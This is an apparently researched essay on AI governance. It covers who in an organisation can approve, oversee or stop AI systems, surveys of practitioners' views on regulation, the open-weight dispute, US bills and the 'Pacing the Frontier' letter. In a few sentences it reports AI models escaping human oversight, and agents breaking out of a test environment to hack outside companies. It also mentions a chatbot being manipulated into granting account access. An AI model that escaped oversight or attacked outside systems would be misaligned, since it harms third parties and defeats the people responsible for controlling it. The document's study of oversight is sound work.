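- **AI governance and human authority.** People negotiated who would decide, often according to expertise, and regularly went beyond their formal roles.
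- **Iterative refinement.** Teams tried a design, compared the scores with experts' judgement, and revised the design when the two conflicted.
- **Lifecycle and operational constraints.** Staffing, computing budgets and deadlines limited how much oversight a team could keep up.
- **Collaboration and coordination.** Technical and non-technical staff had to agree on what counted as good performance.

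Suksakul and colleagues conclude that people exercise oversight "less as a single checkpoint than as recurring organizational work". They also criticise frameworks such as NIST's for describing good outcomes without settling who may override a system and on what evidence. Their own themes do not settle this either, and are broad enough to fit most software projects. Negotiating authority is useful while a team is designing a chatbot, because the person who knows most can win the argument, but it is much less useful when the chatbot is giving customers dangerous instructions and each person thinks someone else has the right to stop it.

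The study is small and relies on self-reports, but it comes from Bangkok, and few studies of practitioners cover places outside the West. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of industry practitioners and found only nine with participants from Asia. It also found that responsible-AI work had become more professional and routine since 2019, but that many practitioners still lacked training and support from their organisations.

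### Why the person in the loop may not be the overseer

*Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Salgado-Criado, 2025, Journal of Industrial Engineering and Management) uses control theory to define oversight more strictly. A control loop measures a system's behaviour, compares it with a goal and makes adjustments. In a hotel chain, for example, a pricing algorithm tracks bookings and changes room rates. An analyst who approves every new rate is part of that loop. The overseer is outside it, watches both the algorithm and the analyst, and can change their goals, take decisions away from them or shut the whole process down.

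On this definition, a human in the loop is not an overseer, although Gaube and colleagues would call the engineer at the shop's gate an overseer. Salgado-Criado separates the two jobs because people in the loop get tired and stressed, and someone independent needs to notice when their decisions get worse. An organisation that makes one person responsible for the whole loop may also be hiding who made the decisions.

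The dispute is partly about words, but a company that regards the approving engineer as its overseer may have nobody checking whether the approvals are any good.

Oversight loops can sit inside larger ones, so the overseer also needs an overseer, and the chain ends with the board of directors. Salgado-Criado considers operations managers best placed to do the daily oversight, because the board is too distant from the AI and the teams using it are too close.

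The theory accompanies hour-long interviews with ten managers in Spain between March and May 2023. They worked for airlines, hotels, banks and retailers that used AI for tasks such as setting prices, forecasting demand and assessing credit risk. A nuclear plant engineer and a cybersecurity specialist provided a comparison. At first the managers used "oversight" for anything from making decisions to handling exceptions, and Salgado-Criado introduced the control loop to give everyone a shared vocabulary. The definition is therefore the researcher's, while the managers supplied the five dimensions that an organisation should consider when it designs oversight:

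- how significant the decisions are, including many small ones taken together, and whether anyone can reverse them;
- which business, technical, legal and ethical goals the system must meet;
- how fast and complex the system is, and how well people can explain its results;
- what skills the overseer needs, such as knowledge of both the business and the model, independence and resistance to stress;
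- how the organisation's culture and incentives affect the overseer, and who is accountable.

Some problems arose because algorithms pursued the goals their designers had set, so a check for technical errors would not have found them. A hotel's algorithm for choosing photographs for online travel agencies kept picking ones of young girls in swimming pools. These photographs brought in bookings, but the marketing manager had the algorithm adjusted because they did not suit the brand. At a retailer, an algorithm that maximised profit margins made it harder for store managers to clear old stock.

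Salgado-Criado uses such cases to argue that every AI application needs oversight, whatever its level of risk. Only the banks' managers were responsible for applications that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk. Yet any model can get worse as customers or markets change, and small pricing errors across thousands of products can cost a company a great deal. The argument is convincing if oversight of a low-risk system can be as light as a monthly check of a few figures. But Salgado-Criado does not compare the cost of oversight with the losses it prevents, and the interviews took place before AI agents were common at work.

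In every case the managers discussed, a person held the oversight role, mainly so that somebody would be accountable. The managers did not necessarily think people were better at spotting errors.

### Who holds the job

Organisations give primary responsibility for AI governance to different departments. *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) analysed a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories, which the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) carried out in spring 2024. Privacy teams had primary responsibility in 22 per cent of cases, legal and compliance teams in another 22 per cent, IT in 17 per cent, data governance in 10 per cent, ethics and compliance in 6 per cent and security in 5 per cent. Thirty-nine per cent of organisations had an AI governance committee.

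Fuelle and Sentinella suggest that privacy or ethics teams are probably better placed to lead AI governance than IT. Where privacy led, 67 per cent of respondents were confident that their organisation could comply with the AI Act, compared with 36 per cent where IT led. But the survey measured confidence rather than compliance, and it was run by an association of privacy professionals, which makes it an awkward basis for recommending privacy teams. Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP's AI Governance Center, acknowledged in AdExchanger's *Who Actually Owns AI Governance?* that surveying privacy professionals "introduces a little bias". In May 2026 she said, "There isn't a consistent model yet".

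The answer also depends on which decision a survey asks about, since a company might let its head of IT buy a chatbot and its privacy office write the rules for using it. Schellman's *The Enterprise Accountability Gap* (2026), a survey of more than 500 leaders of US enterprises, found that 42 per cent of organisations give the chief information officer or head of IT authority over buying and adopting AI. Another 16 per cent give it to the chief data or AI officer, and 10 per cent to the chief executive. Schellman is an audit firm, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses that an audit could fix.

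*The rise of AI accountability* (2026), from the British standards and certification body BSI, reports that some companies, including HSBC and Deloitte UK, have appointed chief AI officers, while others have widened an existing executive's job, set up councils or left responsibility with business units. BSI found little evidence that any of these models consistently works better than the others, but it favours having a named person in control, whatever their title.

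### A named owner

To see how the structures differ, suppose the software company wants its support chatbot to reset customers' passwords. Support workers currently do this after checking who is asking.

If a chatbot has a named owner, such as the head of customer support, that person asks the engineers for test results, approves changes and is responsible for the consequences. If someone gets the chatbot to give them access to another person's account, the owner can turn the feature off immediately, without calling a meeting. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for software that predicts how long patients will stay in hospital. Its plan names clinical owners with the authority to stop using the software if it behaves abnormally or raises safety concerns.

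The weakness is that the owner judges their own decision. Someone who has promised customers faster password resets has a reason to rate the risk as low, and Schellman warns that nobody else may be able to object. Schellman would keep one accountable executive but require security, legal, compliance and the teams using the system to contribute to the decision.

Owners may also control less than they think. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) points to organisations that carefully document who approves what but leave an agent's configuration to vendor defaults and individual engineers. An engineer might widen a chatbot's permissions for a test and forget to change them back. The framework therefore recommends auditing who can configure an agent and keeping that power away from those who gain most from weak scrutiny.

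### Committees and central offices

A cross-functional committee brings in people who see different risks. If a support team submitted a chatbot proposal, for example, a security specialist would ask how the chatbot checks identities, and a lawyer would ask what personal data it stores. The committee could then approve the proposal, refuse it or limit the chatbot to accounts without payment details.

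According to Fuelle and Sentinella, a core team at the payments company Mastercard screens AI projects and sends potentially high-risk ones to a council of senior leaders. The chief privacy officer and the chief AI and data officer co-chair the council. At the recruitment company Randstad, a steering committee makes key decisions about AI use, and a separate board advises on ethics.

*Who Can Say No?* argues that individuals need the power to refuse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this to groups and holds that a governance council must be able to decide as well as recommend. According to its published description, Mastercard's council advises departments on the actions needed to reduce risks, but it is unclear from this whether the council can block a project.

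Even a committee with authority may stop monitoring a system after approving it. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (2025) draws on interviews with six officials at six German agencies, who generally did not treat governance as continuing after approval or deployment. Only one official reported an AI-specific body with formal authority. A committee that meets monthly also cannot respond the same night to an attack on customers' accounts, and long waits for approval tempt staff to bypass the committee.

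When responsibility is shared, everyone can end up leaving it to someone else. In interviews for *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), industry professionals described new steering committees meant to connect separate departments. Still, some departments did not want to be responsible for AI compliance, especially the paperwork, and thought another department should handle it. Gaube and colleagues' hiring case had the same problem on a smaller scale.

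A central governance office is a permanent team that keeps track of AI systems across the company and applies the same process to all of them. The consultancy BCG built its own tool for this. According to Fuelle and Sentinella, the tool lists every internal and client project and produces an initial risk assessment before work starts. If the project goes ahead, specialists in areas such as engineering, security and law add their findings and the protections they require. A council of senior executives reviews high-risk cases. With such a record, the software company's central office could notice that three departments were about to give their chatbots power over customer accounts.

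Central offices can be too far from the work to spot practical problems. A central office might have approved the first support chatbot because its manuals were accurate, when any support worker could have seen that the advice was impractical. IBM reduces this distance by placing compliance specialists in its business units, and the Canadian telecoms company TELUS does so by training "data stewards" in each part of the company.

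Some central teams also have little power. *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations* (2025) found that these teams often provide templates and training without requiring anyone to use them. Practice seemed more consistent where the organisation specified who must document, review and monitor a system.

### The board and the auditor

The board of directors would set a general limit, for example that no AI system may change a customer's account unless staff can reverse the change, and expect management to report breaches. It would not normally discuss details such as password resets. The case for involving the board is that it can overrule a chief executive who wants to launch a product despite warnings from everyone below.

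Directors depend on what management tells them. Only 54 per cent of organisations in Schellman's survey regularly report on AI governance to their board or an equivalent body, and only 36 per cent of boards regularly discuss the risks of AI from outside suppliers. A board could easily approve strict rules for the company's own chatbot without learning that an update to the company's customer database had added a second chatbot.

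An independent auditor with no stake in launching the product could pick 50 password resets, ask who authorised the chatbot to perform them, and have someone demonstrate the off switch. This might reveal that the person named on the organisation chart has left the company. Leaders' own assessments are a poor substitute for such checks. In Schellman's *Enterprise Reality* (2026), 74 per cent of leaders thought their organisation could pass an AI compliance audit, but only 27 per cent called their governance programme fully mature.

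Audits are also limited because they usually come after the decision. Auditors can report that a system's off switch does not work, but they cannot shut the system down themselves. Companies choose and pay many of their auditors. Auditors may also find it easier to check documents than to test whether people follow them.

Committees and individual decision-makers work best together, because approving a system and stopping it need different kinds of authority. A company can take two weeks to decide whether a chatbot should reset passwords, and having more people review the feature will uncover more problems. But once strangers are taking over accounts, more people will be harmed while the company waits for a committee. It makes sense to require several people's agreement before a risky feature starts and to let one named person stop it. A committee can then decide whether to restart it.

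### Who could stop the system, and who would answer for it

Many organisations do not seem to have worked out how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident. ISACA, an association for people in IT audit, governance, security and privacy, polled more than 3,400 of them worldwide. In its *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026), published in March, 56 per cent did not know how long their organisation would need, 32 per cent thought it would take no more than an hour, and 7 per cent thought it would take longer. Among European respondents, 59 per cent did not know (ISACA, 2026).

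In the full results, published in May in ISACA's *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy* (2026), 39 per cent of respondents did not know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI.

These answers measure what the respondents know, which may differ from what their organisations can do. A privacy officer may not know how to stop a chatbot that an engineer in the same organisation could switch off in seconds. ISACA also sells AI training and credentials, so it benefits from showing that people are unprepared. Still, organisations rely on these professions in an incident, and time spent finding the right engineer delays stopping the system. Another ISACA (2026) release on the poll includes a comment recommending that organisations decide in advance who can halt a process, under what conditions and how fast, and that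 they test the procedure.

The law professor Oren Perez argues in *The Law of Stop* (2026) that stopping a machine is an institutional practice, which requires people to know what they may stop and on what evidence. Giving everyone a stop button would therefore not be enough. Perez describes a man whose clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston in February 2026. Anyone could have pressed the marked button, but riders passed for more than 20 minutes before an employee stopped the escalator, and the man later died.

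Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional authority in informational, economic and societal harms, and technical means in physical harms and cases involving AI agents. The 80 per cent figure probably makes stops look rarer than they are, because a collection of harmful incidents is unlikely to include systems that someone stopped before they did harm.

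ISACA's respondents were also divided over who would be ultimately responsible if AI caused harm or a serious error in their organisation. Twenty-eight per cent named the board or executives, 18 per cent the chief information or technology officer, and 13 per cent the chief information security officer, while 20 per cent did not know. Only 38 per cent were confident that their board understood AI risks and was acting on them.

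## Practitioners who want government rules and practitioners who resist them

If a company's board does not understand AI's risks or act on them, someone outside the company may have to act. Government is the obvious candidate because it can force a company to run safety tests, publish the results or withdraw a product, but practitioners disagree about whether it should.

Few practitioners are for or against regulation in general. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require safety tests for the most capable AI models, but sees no use in banning models that anyone can download. Support for "regulation" therefore means little until someone specifies the rule and the companies it would bind.

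### The case for binding rules

Supporters of regulation do not want a company to be the only judge of its own AI model. A company that tests its own model also decides what counts as passing, and it may lose money each week the model fails.

In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations wrote to the leaders of the US Senate. They asked for binding safety rules that officials, not the labs, would write and enforce, and for independent auditors to examine the models. They cited whistleblowers' accounts and that summer's incidents, in which AI models had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. They welcomed the labs' recent promises of openness, but objected that companies decide how far voluntary promises go. Most of the signatories are civic and consumer groups, such as Common Cause and Consumer Reports, so the letter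 only partly represents practitioners' views, though FAR.AI, which researches AI safety, also signed.

Some people inside companies share the worry. McClain, Kennedy and colleagues interviewed one expert at a private company for the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The expert thought companies had "a ton of responsibility" but doubted that it had much influence on their decisions about what to build and how quickly to release it.

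Supporters also argue that common rules protect careful companies from careless ones. Suppose two labs finish models that might help someone make a dangerous virus. One lab spends eight weeks testing its model, while the other releases its own immediately and signs up the customers both labs wanted. Next time, the careful lab will be tempted to stop after four weeks. If the law requires eight weeks of tests, neither lab gains by skipping them.

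In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Adam Schiff, a Democratic senator from California, applies this reasoning to independent monitors working inside AI companies. He calls such monitors one of the most promising suggestions and wants a law requiring every company to accept them. He also notes that the biggest AI companies are asking for regulation.

This argument is strongest when all the rival labs answer to the same government. A US law would not stop a lab in another country from skipping the tests and taking their customers. Amodei accepts that mandatory testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation to prevent the use of AI to make biological weapons, because that would be in its own interest.

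### The case against early or heavy rules

Opponents worry that lawmakers will write the wrong requirements into law because the technology changes so fast. In 2019, OpenAI waited eight months to release the full version of its language model GPT-2 because it feared malicious use (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021, *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). GPT-2 is extremely weak by 2026 standards. A 2019 law that defined dangerous models as those at least as capable as GPT-2 would now cover almost every language model in use, including many that would hardly help anyone with malicious aims.

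Lawmakers could avoid this by letting an agency write and update the definitions, but the agency may take years. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US think tank, raised this problem in a critique of a proposed framework for frontier AI that used the phrase "critical safety incident". Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later there was still no settled definition of which incidents were serious enough to report. Until this is defined, a company can't know what it must report, and the government can't punish it for failing to report.

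Some practitioners also doubt that lawmakers understand AI. A university expert told Pew's interviewers that in congressional hearings on AI "they don't understand it at all". The same expert still considered regulation very important, so doubts about Congress do not always lead to opposition to regulation.

Another objection is that rules favour large incumbents. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reports that critics, including the Trump administration adviser David Sacks, see a risk of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they were supposed to restrain. If audits and safety paperwork cost $5 million a year, a company with billions in revenue could easily afford them, but a start-up that has raised $15 million would spend a third of that in the first year.

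Lawmakers can answer the objection about cost by exempting small companies. According to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*, Amodei pointed out that Anthropic supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, only after the bill exempted all but the biggest labs. His point is a good reply to the charge that Anthropic wants rules in order to burden start-ups, because the law's costs fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals.

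If the exemption depends on a company's size, a small company's powerful model may escape the rules. Amodei would instead exempt less capable models, including those from start-ups and universities. A start-up with a very capable model would then have to pay for the same tests as Anthropic. Exempting by capability makes more sense if the purpose is to prevent harm, since a model that can help design a virus is no less dangerous when it comes from a small company.

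Opponents also fear that government rules would harm open research. Academics can study a model most closely if it is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. A lab that keeps its model closed decides which outsiders may examine it and for how long. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open-weight models would favour closed models in the United States and let other countries lead in open ones.

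A rule can effectively ban open models without mentioning them. For example, a law might require developers to cut off users who misuse a model. A company that runs its model on its own servers can close an account, but a developer can't take back weights it has published, so it could comply only by not publishing them in the first place. Lawmakers who want to keep open models legal would have to check each requirement for this effect.

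### What researchers told surveys between 2019 and 2024

Both sides have serious arguments, but it is hard to establish how many practitioners hold each view. Three surveys asked different groups different questions, so their results cannot show whether support for regulation rose or fell.

Zhang and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers between 16 September and 13 October 2019. They emailed 3,030 people with papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading conferences in the field, and 524 (17 per cent) completed at least part of the survey. Each respondent rated how much they would trust five randomly chosen organisations to act in the public's interest if each could strongly shape advanced AI. The scale ran from 0 (no trust) to 3 (a great deal of trust).

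The researchers trusted scientific bodies most. Non-governmental scientific associations and intergovernmental research organisations, such as the particle-physics laboratory CERN, had average trust scores above 2. The European Union scored 1.98 and the United Nations 1.74. The American public had given the UN only 1.06 in a separate 2018 survey. Among companies, OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft scored relatively high, and Facebook scored lowest of the American ones. The US and Chinese governments scored relatively low. Researchers working in the United States gave the US military 0.73, less than half the public's 1.56.

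Fifty-nine per cent of respondents agreed that institutions doing machine-learning research should practise pre-publication review, a serious discussion of a paper's ethical implications before it appears, though only 20 per cent agreed strongly. Companies, universities and government bodies would run these reviews themselves, so a respondent could support the reviews and still oppose a law. Sixty-eight per cent thought AI safety deserved a higher priority, up from 49 per cent in a similar 2016 survey, although a change in the definition of AI safety may explain some of the rise.

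The survey also covered whether researchers should share trained models, the issue in the later argument about open-weight models. While 84 per cent of respondents thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, only 22 per cent thought they must always share the trained model. On average, respondents thought researchers should be encouraged to share their models but not forced to. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academia and industry on sharing. They caution that their sample may underrepresent industry researchers who work on products, because they publish less at these conferences.

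In the summer of 2023, some months after ChatGPT had made AI a political issue, a survey put the question of who should regulate more directly. Axios' *Exclusive survey* reports the answers of 213 computer science professors at 65 of the top 100 US programmes, who replied to an emailed questionnaire between 14 July and 6 August. Asked who should govern AI, they chose:

| Who should govern AI | Share of professors |
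|---|---|
| A federal agency | 37% |
| A global organisation or treaty | 22% |
| Congress | 16% |
| The White House | 4% |
| The private sector | 3% |

Only one in six of the professors thought that AI shouldn't or couldn't be regulated. They clearly rejected self-regulation but didn't agree on a replacement. The most popular option drew 37 per cent, less than a majority, and the options overlap, since Congress would normally have to create a new federal agency. Axios called the professors AI experts, but it had selected them as professors of computer science, and many computer scientists don't work on AI.

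Pew's survey is the most detailed of the three. McClain and colleagues compiled a list of authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, and surveyed 1,013 of them who lived in the United States between 14 August and 31 October 2024. For comparison, they also surveyed 5,410 US adults from a panel that Pew recruits by random sampling.

| View | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
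| More worried that government will regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | about 60% |
| Little or no confidence that government will regulate AI effectively | 53% | 62% |
| Little or no confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their lives | 57% | 55% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |

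The experts were more than four times as likely as the public to be mainly excited about AI, yet nearly as likely to fear weak regulation. Someone who likes the technology may still want the government to regulate it. Trust in regulators seems unlikely to explain why practitioners want regulation, since more than half doubted that the government would regulate AI well, and about as many doubted companies.

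In this survey, 60 per cent of experts at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies. The two groups had similar confidence in the government to regulate AI. Industry experts may trust companies more because they know about precautions that outsiders never see, or because they find it uncomfortable to distrust the people who pay them.

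Nobody knows how many AI experts there are or who they are, so Pew could not weight the experts' answers to match the profession, and the results describe only the people who replied. The question was also broad, so a respondent worried about "too little" regulation might have wanted privacy rules for chatbots, a licence for frontier models or both. All three surveys took place before AI agents were common at work and before the incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed some minds.

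Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* describes a 2026 survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. The survey is sometimes useful in this debate, but its respondents were foreign policy experts, not technologists, and they gave predictions about 2035 rather than preferences. Only 5 per cent expected domestic institutions such as regulators and courts to keep up with AI, and more than 70 per cent thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change.

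Regulatory capture was among these foreign policy experts' main concerns. They fear that AI labs will gain power over the governments supposed to oversee them, which could be a reason to give regulators more staff and independence. Sacks uses the same term for his worry about rules that keep competitors out, which is a reason to regulate less.

### The open-weight letter and Anthropic's reply

The dispute over open models intensified in July 2026, after a Chinese company released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration had considered acting against open models. One option was to sanction Chinese labs for allegedly stealing American research through distillation, using one model's outputs to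 train another.

On 24 July, 25 companies and groups published an open letter urging Washington not to crack down. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta were among them, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reports, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were missing. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. OpenAI's signature was a surprise, because two days before the letter Axios had described it as united with Anthropic against open models. By 3 August there were more than 270 signatories, including:

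- the chip makers AMD and Intel;
- the technology companies Amazon, IBM, SpaceX and Palantir;
- the Linux Foundation, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which develop or distribute open software and models;
- GitHub and Stack Overflow;
- the investors Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator.

All the signatories are organisations, so the letter does not show how many of their engineers agree with it. Many have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, cloud companies rent out the servers, and start-ups pay less in fees to closed labs. These interests make the long list of companies weaker evidence of what practitioners think, though they do not make the arguments wrong.

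In the letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026), the signatories argue that open models make AI cheaper, increase competition and free customers from dependence on one supplier. On safety, they argue that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models that are just as good. They say open models allow many researchers to look for weaknesses, whereas a closed model can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They also argue that if everyone relies on a few closed models, one failure can affect a large part of the economy.

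The signatories admit that developers lose control of model weights once they release them and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to tie protections to "real and demonstrated harms". They defend distillation as a widely used technique and want targeted laws against unlawful copying instead of sweeping restrictions. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says the support for distillation is the only surprising part of the letter.

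Amodei published Anthropic's reply on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it to dominate other countries or repress its own people. A ban on open models would not help, because the most dangerous model might be one a government trains in secret and gives only to its army.

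His second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models themselves will have serious alignment problems, meaning that they pursue goals nobody intended. Open models may be riskier here, since their developers can't easily monitor how people use them or withdraw them after release. But Amodei argued that forbidding US businesses to use these models would achieve nothing, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses. He proposed three other measures:

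- stop selling powerful chips and chip-making equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling;
- crack down on industrial-scale distillation;
- require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Anthropic sells access to closed models. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) presents it as the only frontier lab still defending a business model that Google and OpenAI also depend on. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would hold back some of Anthropic's competitors. The testing requirement is harder to dismiss as self-interest, because it would apply to Anthropic's own models too.

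The two sides agree on some points. Neither wants a ban on open models, and Amodei accepts that they widen access, give customers more control and increase competition, at least for some uses. He also wants targeted laws on distillation. But he doubts that open models necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards, or that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. For example, a capable model might quickly show someone how to turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine would take years. He thinks testing should settle such questions.

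The remaining disagreement is largely about when to demand evidence of danger. The signatories want protections that respond to demonstrated harms, while Amodei wants tests before release. Amodei has the better argument on this point. Tests before release are more valuable for open models than for closed ones, because a developer can switch off or change a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can recall an open one.

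The signatories still have reason to care how the tests work, because a testing rule could prevent the release of some open models without banning open models as a category. Someone must decide which models are "sufficiently capable", and a low threshold would cover many harmless ones. Passing a test is also weak evidence of what an open model can do after someone has removed its safeguards. Testers would have to try removing them first, and a model that failed could not be published as it stood.

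"Pacing the Frontier" appeared the day after this reply. In it, AI company employees, including Amodei, asked for international help to control the speed of automated AI development.

### Three proposals in Congress

As of 4 December 2026, members of Congress had made three major proposals on frontier AI, and none was law. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up AI model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. California, New York and Illinois have already enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

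The oldest of the three is the FRONTIER Act, short for the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, proposed it in July with support from both parties. Its requirements vary with the developer's size and include risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports, and model cards, which are documents that describe a model and its limits (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

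The July version was meant to replace what Scott Peters, a supporter, called "a fifty-state patchwork" in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of that version, notes that it would override state law in only three specific functions and give the government an emergency power, but still describes it as "a visibility bill at heart". Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat and original cosponsor, revised the bill in November. Her version leaves stronger state laws in place but, Transformer reports, sets no binding federal safety standards.

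Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, Targeted News Service reported. It would require a company to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. This resembles the approval gate on the shop's coding agent, with the government in the engineer's place. It could have the same weakness, since an overworked official can approve a model without properly examining it.

The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy released an outline of it on 19 November. Jacobs gives the supporters' argument in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026): "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn’t be the exception". The Act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, impose civil penalties for violations, and give the government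 emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

Transformer also reports that the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended. The act would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. It would involve the government in a company's daily work more than the other two proposals would.

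All three come closer to the 2023 professors' first choice, a federal agency, than to their second, a global body, which no US law could create by itself. A regulator inside the Commerce Department would be less independent than the separate agency that many of the professors probably imagined. The researchers in the 2019 survey, who trusted scientific associations far more than governments, might prefer the FRONTIER Act's independent audits to evaluations by government staff.

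The organisations that wrote to the Senate in September asked for government-set standards, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further. Every proposal gives states that freedom, but Trahan's version of the FRONTIER Act lacks government-set standards. A law that relies on disclosure can show that one lab is more careless than another without making the careless lab change. It therefore protects careful labs less than a binding standard would, but it is also less likely to lock in the wrong requirement.

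Pew's experts doubted that the government would regulate effectively, and the MONITOR Act depends heavily on the government doing so. The framework that the Institute for Security and Technology criticised would have made a government centre evaluate models before release. But the centre could not block a release, and if it missed a deadline the developer could go ahead. The institute concluded that evaluation before release works only if the centre has the staff and tools to keep pace with every frontier release. Even a regulator with the power to block releases would need enough experts to avoid delaying safe models or letting dangerous ones through.

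Signers of the open-weight letter would probably object most to the MONITOR Act, because its approval requirement puts the burden on developers before anyone has demonstrated harm. Amodei, by contrast, argues for testing before release, and all three proposals include some form of evaluation.

Opponents of early rules might be reassured that most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, which would give officials time to settle what counts as a frontier model or a reportable incident. The delay is a serious drawback for people who want binding rules because of what happened in summer 2026. Even if Congress had passed the Act in December, most of its protections would not begin until mid-2028.

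## AI company staff who want shared limits on speed and on military use

Some staff at frontier labs worry that certain decisions, such as how fast AI should improve, are too large for any one reviewer, company or country. They want companies, and eventually countries, to accept the same limits. An engineer at the online shop can save a table by refusing to let the coding agent delete it, but a lab that holds back its next model for six months of safety work does not delay its rivals, so the public faces a similar model almost as soon as it would have otherwise. Even the strictest proposal in Congress would bind only companies within reach of US law.

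Lab staff argued for shared limits in two open letters in 2026. In February, employees of Google and OpenAI opposed two military uses of AI. In July, employees of several labs asked for a way to slow AI development, and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI later proposed their own plans.

### What "Pacing the Frontier" asks for

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked outside companies (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

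Mowshowitz reprints the full letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories begin by noting that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They write that nobody can predict how much this would speed up progress, but that capabilities might grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. Society may then need more time to improve security and oversight. Competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. The signatories therefore ask the US government to support international work on the technology and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

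Automated research worries these staff because each better model does more of the work of building the next one. Suppose a lab needs 12 months to build a new generation of models, and each generation shortens the work on the next by a third. The following generations would take 8 months, then a little over 5, then about 3.5. A safety test that takes people 3 months would take up a quarter of the first period but most of the last.

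The signatories want governments and companies to be able to slow down later, but do not ask anyone to do so now. Fortune (2026) described the request as one for tools to use "if it ever becomes necessary". Someone who thinks today's pace is safe could therefore sign without contradiction.

Some critics found this much too cautious. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, went through the text clause by clause in comments that Mowshowitz quotes. Soares objected to the opening statement that a good future is "not guaranteed", arguing that the authorities would close a bridge at once if engineers disagreed over whether its chance of collapsing was small or very large. Soares also wanted the signatories to ask for an option to stop, instead of an option to "buy time".

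Mowshowitz shares many of Soares's fears but thinks many people would not have signed if the text had said "stop". That is probably right, but because the wording is vague, the number of signatures is little guide to how much of a slowdown any signatory would accept.

### Who signed

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list of signatories on the day of publication. It has 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic employed 533 of the signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. More people signed later, and Willison quotes a total of 1,324.

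Mowshowitz also reports an estimate by Andrew Trask, who compared the list on the evening of 28 July with the number of people LinkedIn showed at each company:

| Employer | Signatories that evening | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

Google's share is the least reliable. The list groups everyone at Google together, including a security executive at Google Cloud, while the staff number seems to cover only Google DeepMind.

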